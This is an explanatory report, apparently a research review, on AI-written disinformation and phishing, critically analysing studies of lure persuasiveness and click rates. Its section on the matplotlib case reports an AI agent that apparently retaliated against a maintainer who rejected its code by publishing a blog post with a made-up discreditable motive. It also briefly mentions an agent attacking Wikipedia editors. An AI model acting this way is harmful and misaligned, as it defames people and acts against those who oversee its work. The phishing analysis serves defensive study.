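Fake sites may be becoming less important, since an operator who can place a story in a real newspaper has less need for a model to build a fake one. More than half of the Armenian stories that DFRLab examined first appeared in established Turkish outlets, and Storm-1516's accounts then cited them as "Turkish media reports". DFRLab found no technical links between the outlets and did not establish that they had cooperated with the operation. VIGINUM and other researchers see a wider shift towards placing stories in real foreign outlets.

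Better production doesn't guarantee an audience either. Before France's local elections in March 2026, the operators falsely claimed that Pierre-Yves Bournazel, a candidate for mayor of Paris, would turn the Pompidou Centre into a migrant shelter. The story flopped, according to *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*.

### An attack written by an AI agent

People chose the target in all of these operations, but in February 2026 an AI agent may have chosen its own. An agent called MJ Rathbun had proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The project requires a human to be involved in new code, and the volunteers had reserved this task for beginners. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a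 blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a personal attack of about 1,100 words on its author, Shambaugh. The rejection discussed in the attack was real, but the agent made up a discreditable motive for it. Shambaugh says the agent's posts also contained obvious factual errors. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

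The person who set up the agent then came forward anonymously. They had told it to fix errors in scientific software and blog about its work, and said they usually sent it only five to ten words at a time. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. A file describing the agent's personality included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but none to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for overcoming a model's refusals.

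Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted a chatbot for it. The agent worked for 59 hours without a break and produced long posts faster than a person could have, which supports the first explanation. But the operator is anonymous, could have made up the personality file, and could have sent the agent messages during those hours. The percentages are Shambaugh's judgment, and there isn't enough public evidence to settle the question.

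About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. Although this figure is an impression rather than a systematic count, it suggests that the attack persuaded some readers without forged documents or paid accounts. The agent still depended on a person for its accounts, its blog and permission to publish without review. In a similar case, 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it.

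### Deliberate fabrication and model error

A model can also produce false statements about a person when nobody wants it to. In covering the matplotlib case, the technology news site Ars Technica printed several quotes from Shambaugh, then withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh, whose blog blocks AI programs, suspects that a model could not open the page and produced plausible quotes instead.

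Those quotes didn't accuse anyone, but a chatbot can produce a false accusation in the same way. If it lacks the facts about a person, it may continue with whatever text is likely. The result is false but isn't disinformation, because nobody knew it was false when it appeared. The agent's attack on Shambaugh is harder to classify. If the operator's account is true, no person intended the accusation, but the agent wrote the post to criticise him.

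Chatbots can also repeat accusations that people have fabricated. In an audit described in NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals*, leading Western chatbots repeated false stories linked to Storm-1516 32% of the time. Dougan told the Moscow conference in January 2025 that spreading a story through many outlets also affects future AI. Readers may not be able to tell from a chatbot's wording whether the model made up an accusation or found it on a fake site. Tracing the claim can help, because a model's own invention has no earlier source, such as the articles, videos and accounts that an operation leaves behind.

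## What makes this text persuasive?

Researchers usually explain why lures work by citing the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles, which he proposed as general reasons people agree to requests. The principles are much older than language models, and honest advertisers and charities use them too.

| Principle | Why people comply | How it appears in a lure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | They defer to officials and experts | The sender poses as a manager or a bank |
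| Scarcity | They fear missing a limited chance | The message sets a short deadline |
| Liking | They help people who seem friendly or similar | The sender is warm or claims a shared interest |
| Reciprocity | They return favours | A gift or an offer of help comes before the request |
| Social proof | They follow what others do | The sender says that colleagues have already complied |
| Commitment | They act in line with earlier promises | The request follows from something the recipient agreed to |

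*Persuasion and Phishing* (2024), a study of 200 phishing emails, found authority in 116 of them, liking in 98, scarcity in 68 and social proof in only 7. These counts show which principles attackers favour but don't measure which ones work, and studies disagree about that. According to *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024), one study found social proof the most effective, while others found that authority, reciprocity and commitment worked best and ranked social proof and scarcity among the least effective.

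The same cue can also make people more suspicious of an email. *SoK: Human-Centered Phishing Susceptibility* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people were more likely to classify an email as phishing when it used authority and scarcity. Chen and colleagues cite research in which scarcity had the same effect, but adding authority made lures harder to recognise. The effect of a cue probably depends on the setting, since an order from the IT department is routine in some workplaces and odd in others.

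### Do models use more of the principles?

Chen and colleagues conclude from earlier research that model-written phishing combines more principles of persuasion, while human-written phishing relies mainly on authority and scarcity. Much of the evidence comes from *PEEK* (2024), a study by several of the same researchers. *PEEK* repeatedly retrained a model to write more realistic phishing, so the broader mix may partly reflect that training. The mix may also depend on the pretext. *PEEK* suggests that authority and social proof are more common in banking lures, and reciprocity and scarcity in requests for donations.

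A bigger problem is that models also add these cues to harmless text. Chen and colleagues used software to score phishing and harmless messages on 21 pairs of principles, including each principle paired with itself. In human-written text, every pair they report scored higher in phishing than in harmless messages. In model-written text, only two pairs did, by tiny margins, while twelve scored slightly lower and seven showed no significant difference.

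The researchers then calculated how much of the change was specific to phishing:

κ = δ(phishing) − δ(harmless)

Each δ is the median score for a pair in model-written messages minus the median in human-written ones. A positive κ means that the score rises more in phishing than in harmless messages, but κ was negative for most pairs. For example, the score for liking paired with itself rose by 0.70 in phishing and 0.81 in harmless messages, so κ was about −0.11.

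Models seem to write persuasively whether or not the message is a fraud, though the messages came from several public datasets, and differences between them may explain part of the result. A high count of persuasion principles in a model's lures is weak evidence that the model is being especially manipulative, because its honest notices may have just as many.

A conversation also gives a scammer more opportunity to use the principles. Chen and colleagues compared model-written phone scams of a single message with ones that ran over several turns. The average score for liking was 0.41 in the single messages and 1.00 in the conversations, and the gaps for reciprocity and social proof were similar. Within the conversations, authority was high from the scammer's first turn, while reciprocity rose from 0.24 in the first turn to 0.61 in the sixth, as the scammer began to offer help. The single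 messages and the conversations came from different datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation.

### Does personal detail make a lure more convincing?

The six principles describe how a message pushes its reader to act. Personal details instead make the pretext seem to fit the reader's life. Francia and colleagues tested how much detail helps in their 2026 survey of 180 US working adults.

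Each participant supplied their name, workplace, job title and responsibilities, along with a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Each level added to the information in the one before. Participants saw the emails in random order and gave 1,436 usable ratings.

| Level | Information added | Average rating (0–100) | Said they would open the link |
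|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

On average, each step up in level made an email 2.40 points more convincing and raised the odds that people said they would click by 28%. These figures come from a secondary analysis that assumes every step adds the same amount. The main analysis compared each level with the first, and only level 4 clearly changed whether people said they would click. The total gain in the ratings was also modest, at about 8 points on a scale where individual ratings typically varied by 30.

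Detail also changed what people said they would do if they didn't click. At every level, about half of these responses were to investigate. The share who would report the message fell from 37% at level 1 to 28% at level 4, while the share who would delete it rose from 14% to 20%. As a share of all responses, including clicks, reporting fell from about 25% to 16%. If people behave the same way at work, more of them could click on a detailed lure and fewer could report it to their employer.

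Participants in this survey knew that every email was simulated phishing. In more than a third of responses, they still chose to open the link, which suggests that they were imagining how they would react if they didn't know. The survey included no legitimate emails for comparison, and participants couldn't choose to ignore a message. The results can therefore show which level seemed more convincing, but not how many people would click in a real inbox. Czybik and colleagues found that in real inboxes, the longest profiles were associated with fewer clicks.

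### Why a coworker's name may matter

Level 4 added a coworker and a project together, so the survey can't show which helped. But the researchers also sorted the emails by their apparent sender. GPT-4o never used the coworker as the sender. When the sender was a named person who mentioned the coworker, 47.3% of participants said they would click, compared with 31.0% when the sender was a department or an organisation.

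All 300 emails in which a named person mentioned the coworker were at level 4, so the extra information could explain the gap between the two groups. Comparing only level 4 emails avoids that problem. Based on the published percentages, those 300 emails received about 142 stated clicks (47%), and the other 58 at that level received about 12 (21%). The model had the same kinds of information for both groups, so how it used that information may matter a great deal. However, the second group is small, and the model chose the senders, so other differences between the emails could also explain the result.

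KSL's news report on the research, *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, attributes to the university the claim that people are 2.3 times more likely to click on a message that mentions a coworker than on one from a generic organisation. The survey's percentages give a smaller ratio, about 1.5. The 2.3 figure appears to be the odds ratio between levels 4 and 1, which was 2.29. Odds are the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click, so an odds ratio exaggerates the difference if readers take it as a ratio of probabilities.

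### When details backfire

Francia and colleagues asked participants what had and hadn't convinced them in the emails they rated highest and lowest. The researchers sorted 701 usable answers by theme and noted whether each comment counted for or against the email.

| Theme | Comments | Share in the email's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, favours and rewards | 95 | 76% |
| Personal relevance | 329 | 67% |
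| Urgency and pressure | 82 | 52% |
| Style | 326 | 47% |
| Sender | 145 | 42% |
| Requested action | 161 | 24% |
| Channel | 62 | 6% |

Personal relevance usually helped, but a third of the comments about it were negative. One email told a participant to bring lesson plans, which weren't part of their job, and another referred to a team that didn't exist at the participant's workplace. Participants had described their own jobs, so the model probably introduced many of these errors when it built a story around the facts. An attacker who uses web searches would start with less reliable facts and could make more mistakes.

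Almost all comments about the channel a message came through were negative. Some participants said that a real request of that kind would come by phone or on Microsoft Teams. Workplace habits like these are rarely public, so a model may have information about someone's job and current project but not about how their colleagues share files.

The survey asked everyone for reasons on both sides, so the table shows what people notice when they examine an email closely, but not how much each theme influenced their choice. People may also be unaware of some of the cues that affect them.

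### Are a model's text messages more convincing than a person's?

*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024; revised journal version, August 2026), by the same group, compared a model with human writers. The researchers collected personal information from 25 volunteers. For each volunteer, GPT-4 wrote six phishing text messages and students wrote another six from the same instructions. The messages concerned the volunteer's job, a hobby or a possession they had shown on social media. Volunteers ranked their 12 messages from most to least convincing, then marked the point above which they would click.

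They placed 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students' above that point. The difference of 6.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's. The average rankings were nearly identical. GPT-4 is an old model, and the students were novices working under time limits, so the study doesn't show how current models compare with skilled attackers.

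News coverage overstated this result. According to KSL, AI matched or outperformed humans in 80% of cases. In the published paper, GPT-4 did better with 12 of the 25 volunteers, the students did better with seven, and six were ties. GPT-4 therefore matched or outperformed the students in 72% of cases, while the students matched or outperformed GPT-4 in 52%. KSL also reports that volunteers identified the writer correctly 52% of the time, and the paper confirms that they did no better than chance.

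The topic of a message made a clearer difference than its author. Volunteers said they would click on 38% of the messages about their job, 19% of those about a hobby and 17% of those about something on social media. The higher rate for job messages was statistically significant. All three kinds contained personal information, so the amount of detail alone doesn't explain the result. People may be more used to work messages that ask them to do something.

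Of the 25 volunteers, 17 said that relevant details made some messages convincing, and 17 said that irrelevant, inaccurate or vague details made others suspicious. Only eight mentioned urgency or scarcity.

### The V-Triad

These results fit a theory called the V-Triad, which Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, used to write phishing emails by hand. Arun Vishwanath, one of the paper's authors, developed it from real phishing emails and other deceptive content. According to the theory, a lure succeeds when it doesn't arouse suspicion, which depends on three qualities:

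- **Credibility** is whether the message looks legitimate, for instance because it carries a familiar name or brand.
- **Compatibility** is whether it makes sense for this recipient to get this message now. A notice about a class schedule may look perfect but will fail with a student at another university.
- **Customisability**, despite its name, is whether a message or website behaves as the recipient expects when they use it.

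According to the theory, recipients also differ in how accurately they judge online risks, and those with strong media habits are more likely to respond without thinking. A lure that fits their routine gives them no reason to stop. Pressure can make someone hurry, but it can also signal that something is unusual. About half of the comments on urgency in the 2026 survey were negative, and one participant wrote that pressure made them more alert to the possibility of "something fishy".

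In the V-Triad, Heiding and colleagues list deadlines, a form of pressure, among the cues that can make a message credible, since real notices have them too. Surveys may underestimate the effect of pressure because a deadline works partly by leaving people little time to think, while survey participants can take as long as they like and lose nothing by waiting. Most of the evidence that fit matters more than pressure therefore comes from settings where pressure is weakest.

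The theory is also hard to test because fit is difficult to judge before someone reacts. Participants in the 2023 experiment gave contradictory reasons for clicking or not clicking, and cues that put some people off persuaded others. Emails written by hand with the V-Triad drew more clicks than those GPT-4 wrote without it. But the researchers sent the same email to everyone in a group, so the experiment tested fit with a student population rather than with individuals.

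### What makes a scandal post convincing?

A scandal post usually has to appeal to a large audience, so its writer can't rely on details about one person's job or routine. Proposed explanations for its appeal include attacks on reputation, novelty, moral anger, false precision and imitation of journalism. Most come from research on falsehoods that people wrote. Studies of model-written text mostly count words and don't test whether those words persuade anyone.

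The broadest count of persuasive techniques is by Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025), in *PCoT*. They had five language models look for six strategies in news articles and social media posts, some credible and some disinformation. The strategies differ from Cialdini's principles because they describe ways of arguing:

- **Attack on reputation:** criticising a person or group instead of addressing the issue.
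- **Simplification:** reducing a problem to one cause or a false choice.
- **Distraction:** drawing attention away from the main topic.
- **Manipulative wording:** using loaded, exaggerated or confusing language.
- **Justification:** supporting a claim with an explanation or appeal, such as an expert's opinion.
- **Call:** urging readers to act or think in a certain way.

The models detected at least one strategy in 92% of the disinformation texts and 72% of the credible ones. The first four strategies were more common in disinformation, while justification and calls were about equally common in both.

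The overall difference is of limited use to a reader trying to identify disinformation. In one of the study's datasets, about a third of the texts were disinformation. At that rate, finding a persuasion strategy in a text would raise the chance that it is disinformation only from 33% to 39%. Finding none would lower the chance to 12%, which is more informative, but few texts have none.

The labels are also uncertain because models assigned them. On articles that people had already labelled, the models averaged an F1 score of 0.72 out of 1, a measure that is lowered by both missed strategies and false alarms. A model that recognised a story as false might also have been more likely to label its wording manipulative.

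Scandal posts attack reputations almost by definition, since accusing someone of a crime attacks their reputation whether or not the accusation is true. The study also covered many other subjects, such as health and climate change, but didn't measure whether readers believed the texts. It therefore shows that attacks on reputation are typical of disinformation, but not that they make it persuasive.

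### Novelty and anger

Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro (2026), in *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content*, review earlier research on why false news attracts attention. False news tends to be more novel than true news, and people on social media respond to it with fear, disgust and surprise. An invented scandal has an advantage because its writer can make it as surprising as they like. The earlier research concerned falsehoods written by people, and the 2026 study didn't test novelty in model-written ones.

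To measure emotional language, the researchers collected true and false news articles in Portuguese and had three models from 2024 write comparable ones. They then used software to count words in categories such as anger or informal language. The table shows how the models' false articles differed from the human ones.

| Word category | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −33% | −51% | −40% |
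| Anxiety | −46% | −44% | −39% |
| All negative emotion | +5% | +9% | +22% |
| Positive emotion | +70% | +77% | +79% |
| Informal language | −64% | −54% | −64% |

The models used fewer words for anger and anxiety. Human writers of false news may use angry language to provoke readers. Rodrigues and colleagues describe the models' writing as less negative in general, but their figures show no drop in negative words overall, only small increases that were not statistically significant.

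If anger helps a scandal spread, a model's usual style could be a disadvantage. The researchers suspect that safety training makes models avoid upsetting language, but they didn't test this. Operators can also ask for a harsher tone or use altered models, as CopyCop appears to do. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since an earlier study that the researchers review found that GPT-3's false stories in English about COVID-19 were more emotional than human ones. The software also counts a broader category than moral anger, which is the feeling that someone has done wrong and deserves punishment. A report that an official stole aid money may make readers feel moral anger without using any angry words.

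The increase in positive language also appeared in true articles, where the models used more than twice as many positive words as human writers. This resembles what Chen and colleagues found in phishing, where models made honest and deceptive messages more persuasive in similar ways.

### False precision and the look of journalism

The invented scandals described earlier often include exact sums, such as the price of the Bugatti. These figures may make an accusation more believable by suggesting that someone has seen the paperwork, but none of the studies above tests whether they do.

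It is also unclear whether models write more precisely than people. One study that Rodrigues and colleagues review found more numbers in model-written text than in human text, while Chen and colleagues report fewer in model-written phishing. Counting the numbers in a text is a poor measure of false precision, because an invented price counts the same as a real date.

There is better evidence that models can imitate the look of journalism. In the Portuguese study, the models' false articles were longer than those written by people and used much less informal language. People who write false news often sound as if they are posting on social media, but the models kept the tone of a news report. The models were also more formal than human writers in true articles, so this seems to be their normal style.

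A formal style can make a false story seem credible because real news is also written formally. Citing experts can have the same effect. Modzelewski and colleagues count it as justification and found it about equally often in credible and false texts. Quoting an authority therefore doesn't mark an article as false, and an invented quotation is hard to spot without checking its source.

The closest test of how a professional tone affects readers is the DCWeekly experiment by Wack and colleagues, in which the site's credibility stayed about the same when a model rewrote its articles. An invented crime is a much stronger claim than the site's ordinary slanted news, so a professional tone may not be enough to make readers believe it.

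## How often do people click on lures written by models?

Researchers who sent model-written lures to real inboxes have recorded click rates from about 4% to 56%. The two pipelines that search the web for information about each recipient had click rates of about 10% (Czybik and colleagues) and 54% (Heiding and colleagues). *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (Galiopoulos, Bethany and colleagues, 2024) compared lures written by GPT-4 with lures written by people in an experiment at a large US university. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested several models on older volunteers.

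| Study | Participants | Model | Compared with | Click rate for the model's lures | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 university volunteers | GPT-4 | A real phishing email and one written by hand | 30% to 44% | None; they expected marketing emails |
| Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2023 data | About 9,000 university staff | GPT-4 | Human-written lures from the month before | 4.0% to 25.6% | Monthly tests were routine |
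| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 data | 101 university volunteers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Spam and an email by human experts | 54%, or 56% with human help | None; they expected marketing emails |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university staff | Small open-weight models and GPT-4o | Human-written spear phishing and generic phishing | 10.4% for spear phishing, 3.7% for generic | A briefing one week before |
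| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | Models from five companies | Nothing | 4.5% of messages, 11% of people | They knew they were in a study of email |

Readers can learn little about the models by comparing click rates from different studies. For example, the university staff studied by Hydari and colleagues clicked on 12.5% of ordinary simulated phishing, more than the 10.4% for the model's spear phishing in Germany. Comparisons within a study are more useful, because the groups at least have the same employer or were recruited in the same way. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these results may not hold for current ones.

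### The largest test of spear phishing

Czybik and colleagues, who presented their results in August 2026, ran their experiment as part of the regular phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. They could send spear phishing only to the 4,010 employees whose email addresses were linked to public information. They randomly picked 100 of these employees to receive emails written by a human expert and 600 to receive generic phishing. The other 3,310 received emails generated by the pipeline. All 3,731 employees without public information received generic phishing.

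The researchers sent each of two generic messages to about half of the people in the generic groups. GPT-4o wrote one, an invitation to a survey about the university's internal communication, and the researchers chose it from three drafts. They adapted the other, a fake password reset for the university's file-sharing service, from an earlier training exercise.

| Lure | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Share of delivered messages |
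|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing by the pipeline | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing by a human expert | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic phishing by GPT-4o | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic phishing by people | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for the pipeline and conclude that it almost triples the rate for generic phishing. They divided the pipeline's clicks by the number of messages sent, but for the other three groups they divided by the number delivered. Using the number delivered would make the pipeline's rate 10.4%.

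The paper reports the increase as 2.74 times. That number matches the ratio of all spear phishing (10.8%) to all generic phishing (3.9%), so it seems to include the human expert's messages, which did much better than the pipeline's. Without them, the ratio is 2.6.

### A fairer comparison

A bigger problem with the headline ratio is that everyone who received spear phishing had public information online, while 85% of the people who received generic phishing had none. The two groups may also differ in their jobs, how much email they get and how often they read it.

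The 600 employees who had public information but received generic phishing allow a fairer comparison. The paper's appendix gives their results in three groups, based on the length of the profile the pipeline had built.

| Public information | Pipeline's spear phishing | Generic, GPT-4o | Generic, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 7.6% (7 of 92) | 3.3% (3 of 91) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 7.2% (6 of 83) | 6.1% (6 of 98) |
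| Most | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.6% (5 of 89) | 5.3% (5 of 94) |
| All three groups | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 4.9% (14 of 283) |
| None | Not sent | 3.2% (47 of 1,471) | 4.0% (65 of 1,635) |

Employees with public information about them clicked on 5.9% of the generic messages, while those without any clicked on 3.6%. The pipeline's 10.4% is about 1.8 times the rate for generic phishing among similar people. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.2 to 2.5 times, because there were only 32 clicks on generic messages in this comparison. The pipeline probably did increase clicks, but "almost triple" overstates the increase.

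The pipeline's advantage also depends on which generic message it is compared with. Its rate is 2.1 times that of the password reset but only 1.5 times that of GPT-4o's survey invitation, and the second difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06).

Employees without public information may have clicked less partly because more of their accounts were unused. Only 83% of the generic messages sent to them arrived, compared with 91% of those sent to employees with public information. If nobody read the mail in some of the accounts that did receive messages, those accounts would have lowered the click rate without anyone being more careful.

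The number of targets determines how much an increase in the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4% helps an attacker. If 20 people each decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks rises from 70% to 89%. With several hundred recipients, someone is almost certain to click at either rate.

### Why did people with long profiles click less?

Among employees with the most public information about them, the click rate was only slightly higher for spear phishing (6.3%) than for generic phishing (5.5%). Among those with the least, the rates were 12.7% for spear phishing and 5.5% for generic phishing.

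Czybik and colleagues attribute this to less specific messages, but these employees may also be more careful with email. If so, they should also have clicked less on generic phishing, but their rate was close to that of the other groups. This is some evidence against greater care as the explanation, though this group made only ten clicks on generic messages, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

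A third explanation is the pretexts, since well-known academics may get so many invitations like the pipeline's that they ignore even well-written ones. That would lower their click rate for this kind of spear phishing without affecting their response to a password-reset lure.

### What else could have affected the German results?

The spear phishing and generic phishing messages differed in pretext as well as in personal detail. The university's own exercises show how much the pretext can matter. In 2024 it sent academic staff a fake Outlook password reset, and 5.3% clicked. It sent non-academic staff a similar message about Webex, and 7.0% clicked. If the experiment's generic message had done as well as the Webex one, staff would have clicked on the pipeline's messages about 1.5 times as often as on the generic one. The researchers suggest that click rates were lower in their experiment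 because staff had become better at spotting such messages, but they also mention holidays and inactive accounts as possible reasons.

The messages also came from different models. GPT-4o, a commercial model, wrote the generic message, while a much smaller open-weight model wrote the spear phishing. This probably made the benefit of personal detail look smaller than it would have if the same model had written both.

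A week before the first message, the university sent all employees a briefing with training material, telling them that a phishing exercise was coming but not exactly when. It asked them to delete suspicious messages and not to click on links. The researchers consider their click rates a lower bound, citing an earlier experiment in which people clicked more when they had not been warned. Every group received the warning, but it may have protected people better against familiar password-reset messages than against invitations that fitted their work.

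The university also put the sending server on its spam filter's allowlist, which guaranteed that the filter wouldn't stop the messages. An attacker wouldn't have this advantage, but it may not have made much difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 messages when the researchers exposed it to their attacks.

The clearest result in the experiment is the 24.2% click rate for the human expert's lures. The expert and the pipeline used the same number of web pages per person and the same invented senders, so the expert's higher rate probably comes from how the expert chose and used the details. The group was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 34%, but even the lower end is well above the pipeline's rate.

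A more advanced model could write more convincing messages than one researcher with seven minutes per person, so there is no obvious reason to treat the expert's result as an upper bound for such models, as Czybik and colleagues do.

### The experiment with 101 volunteers

The experiment by Heiding and colleagues had a much higher click rate but far fewer participants. The researchers assigned volunteers at random to four groups and sent each person one kind of lure. They report most of the results as percentages, which fit these counts:

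| Lure | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Email by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Fully automated AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a result. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simplest formula for a click rate p in a group of n people is:

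p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the fully automated group, the click rate (p) is 0.54 and the group size (n) is 26. The standard error is about 0.098, so the margin is 19 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 35% to 73%. The table uses Wilson's method, as the researchers did. This method is more accurate for small groups and gives a slightly lower upper limit of 71%.

The experiment was too small to support the paper's conclusion that AI performed on par with human experts. The two click rates were almost identical, but the interval for the difference runs from 28 percentage points in the experts' favour to 27 in AI's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points, the experiment would have needed about 375 people in each group.

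The AI-written messages had a click rate 42 percentage points higher than the adapted spam, with an interval from 20 to 65, a gap that is hard to explain by chance. But the spam was a weak comparison. It advertised a research workshop that charged a fee, and the researchers had taken it from their own inboxes and toned it down until email providers stopped blocking it. The result shows that people click more often on a tailored, well-written message than on a crude one, but it doesn't show that a model writes better lures than a person does.

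A mistake may also have helped the human experts. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link accidentally covered the rest of the message instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13 (38%). The difference isn't statistically significant, and it's unclear why such an error would help. If it did, the experts' click rate would have been lower than 54% without it, and the AI emails might have done better than theirs.

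### Why did so many volunteers click?

The volunteers had signed up through flyers and university mailing lists in return for a $5 gift card or donation. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails but didn't mention phishing or click tracking. An email about a volunteer's research was therefore close to what they had agreed to receive. This probably raised the click rate in every group and may have helped the tailored emails most.

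The emails were not on an allowlist, so they had to get through the recipients' ordinary filters. The researchers dropped some of the spam they had considered for the control group because filters blocked it in early tests. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to messages that arrive, not how many would arrive in a real campaign.

According to the 2024 version of the study, only 60 of the 101 participants clicked on a link or claimed the reward within a week. Heiding and colleagues suggest that some of the others may not read their email regularly, so the click rate among people who saw the messages could be higher than the rate among all participants. That is plausible, but the click rate among those 60 would be too high an estimate, because the group includes everyone who clicked and leaves out anyone who read the email, ignored it and forgot about the reward.

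About 40% of the people in the two AI groups who explained their reaction said personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. This suggests that the details made the AI emails more convincing, though people may not know what influenced them. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender's address.

### The 2023 experiment

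In the earlier experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 112 volunteers received an email offering a Starbucks gift card. There were four versions:

| Version | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% to 28% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 30% to 44% |
| Written by hand with the V-Triad | 69% to 79% |
| Written by GPT-4, guided by people using the V-Triad | 43% to 81% |

The lower figure in each range includes everyone in the group. The higher one leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered a later survey, on the assumption that they hadn't read the email. This exclusion has the same bias as counting only active participants in 2024, because it removes only people who didn't click. In the last group, it removed nearly half the participants.

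These rates are also high for reasons unrelated to who or what wrote the emails. The participants had joined the study for a gift card, so an offer of another one fitted their expectations. Anyone who hadn't clicked after three days received the same email again. Each email did have a footer saying it was part of a study and not from Starbucks, but only one person mentioned noticing it.

Heiding and colleagues cite the change from 2023 to 2024 as evidence that models had become more deceptive. In 2023, people clicked on emails written by GPT-4 alone less often than on human-written ones, but a year later the automated system's emails matched the human-written ones. Better models may explain part of the improvement, but the 2024 system also researched each recipient, whereas GPT-4 had written a single email for its whole group. The human-written emails also changed topic, from a gift card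 to a research job, so the two results were measured against different baselines.

### Tests at large organisations

Galiopoulos and colleagues ran a much larger study at a university that tests its staff every month. They looked at lateral phishing, in which a message seems to come from someone inside the organisation. People wrote the lures for October 2023, and GPT-4 wrote those for November.

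| Writer | Pretext | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | A supervisor wants photos for a presentation | 4,539 | 37.5% | 7.7% |
| People | Human resources urgently needs contact details | 4,317 | 15.1% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4 | A supervisor wants party ideas (addressed by name) | 3,022 | 20.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4 | A supervisor wants party ideas (addressed to the team) | 3,048 | 25.6% | 10.2% |
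| GPT-4 | The university has new dining options | 2,925 | 4.0% | 0.2% |

Overall, 26.6% of recipients clicked on the human-written lures and 16.7% clicked on GPT-4's. The shares who entered data were much closer, at 7.3% and 6.8%. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of lure can have a similar impact.

The data don't really support a conclusion about the writer, because the pretexts were different, and a menu is less pressing than a request from human resources. The staff had also just been through the October exercise, and the university had assigned training to those who entered data. Any of these could explain a lower click rate in November.

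Among the lures that seemed to come from a supervisor, the human-written one drew more clicks, but GPT-4's led more recipients to enter data. Of those who clicked on GPT-4's lures, 44% entered data, compared with 21% for the human-written one. This may be because GPT-4's lures asked recipients to edit a shared spreadsheet, and people are used to logging in before they do that.

The two versions of the party message allow the cleanest comparison, because GPT-4 wrote both on the same topic for the same month. The researchers suggest that using the recipient's name made the message more credible, but the click rate was 5.5 points higher for the version addressed to the team. That difference is far more than chance would explain if the university assigned the versions at random. A group greeting may be more normal for a question about a party. This doesn't contradict the German result, because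 a name is a very shallow kind of personal detail.

The researchers also followed the 646 people who entered data in October and were then assigned training. In November, 15% of them entered data again, about twice the rate for all staff. The researchers take this as a sign that the training needs improvement. However, these people were already more likely than others to fall for phishing, and there was no similar untrained group to compare them with, so the training may have lowered their risk while still leaving it above average.

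Two other workplace studies were larger. Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) tested 36,699 people at three organisations with traditional phishing, QR codes and model-written lures. According to Czybik and colleagues, click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and the model-written lures sometimes did better than traditional ones. Nathan Sniegowski's 2025 master's thesis at Marquette University covered 23,743 people and used models with additional training. It found that the models' messages often seemed more credible because they were polished and fitted the context. Both studies used fixed templates, so their results apply to generic phishing, not to messages tailored to each person.

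### The test on older volunteers

Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California for a study of email behaviour. Over a few days, they sent each volunteer one to three phishing emails written by chatbots.

Twelve people, or 11% of recipients, clicked on a link. The paper describes them as "compromised", but the link led straight to an explanation of the study, so they had no chance to give away any information. The researchers sent 268 emails, so the click rate per message was 4.5%, less than half of the pipeline's rate in Germany.

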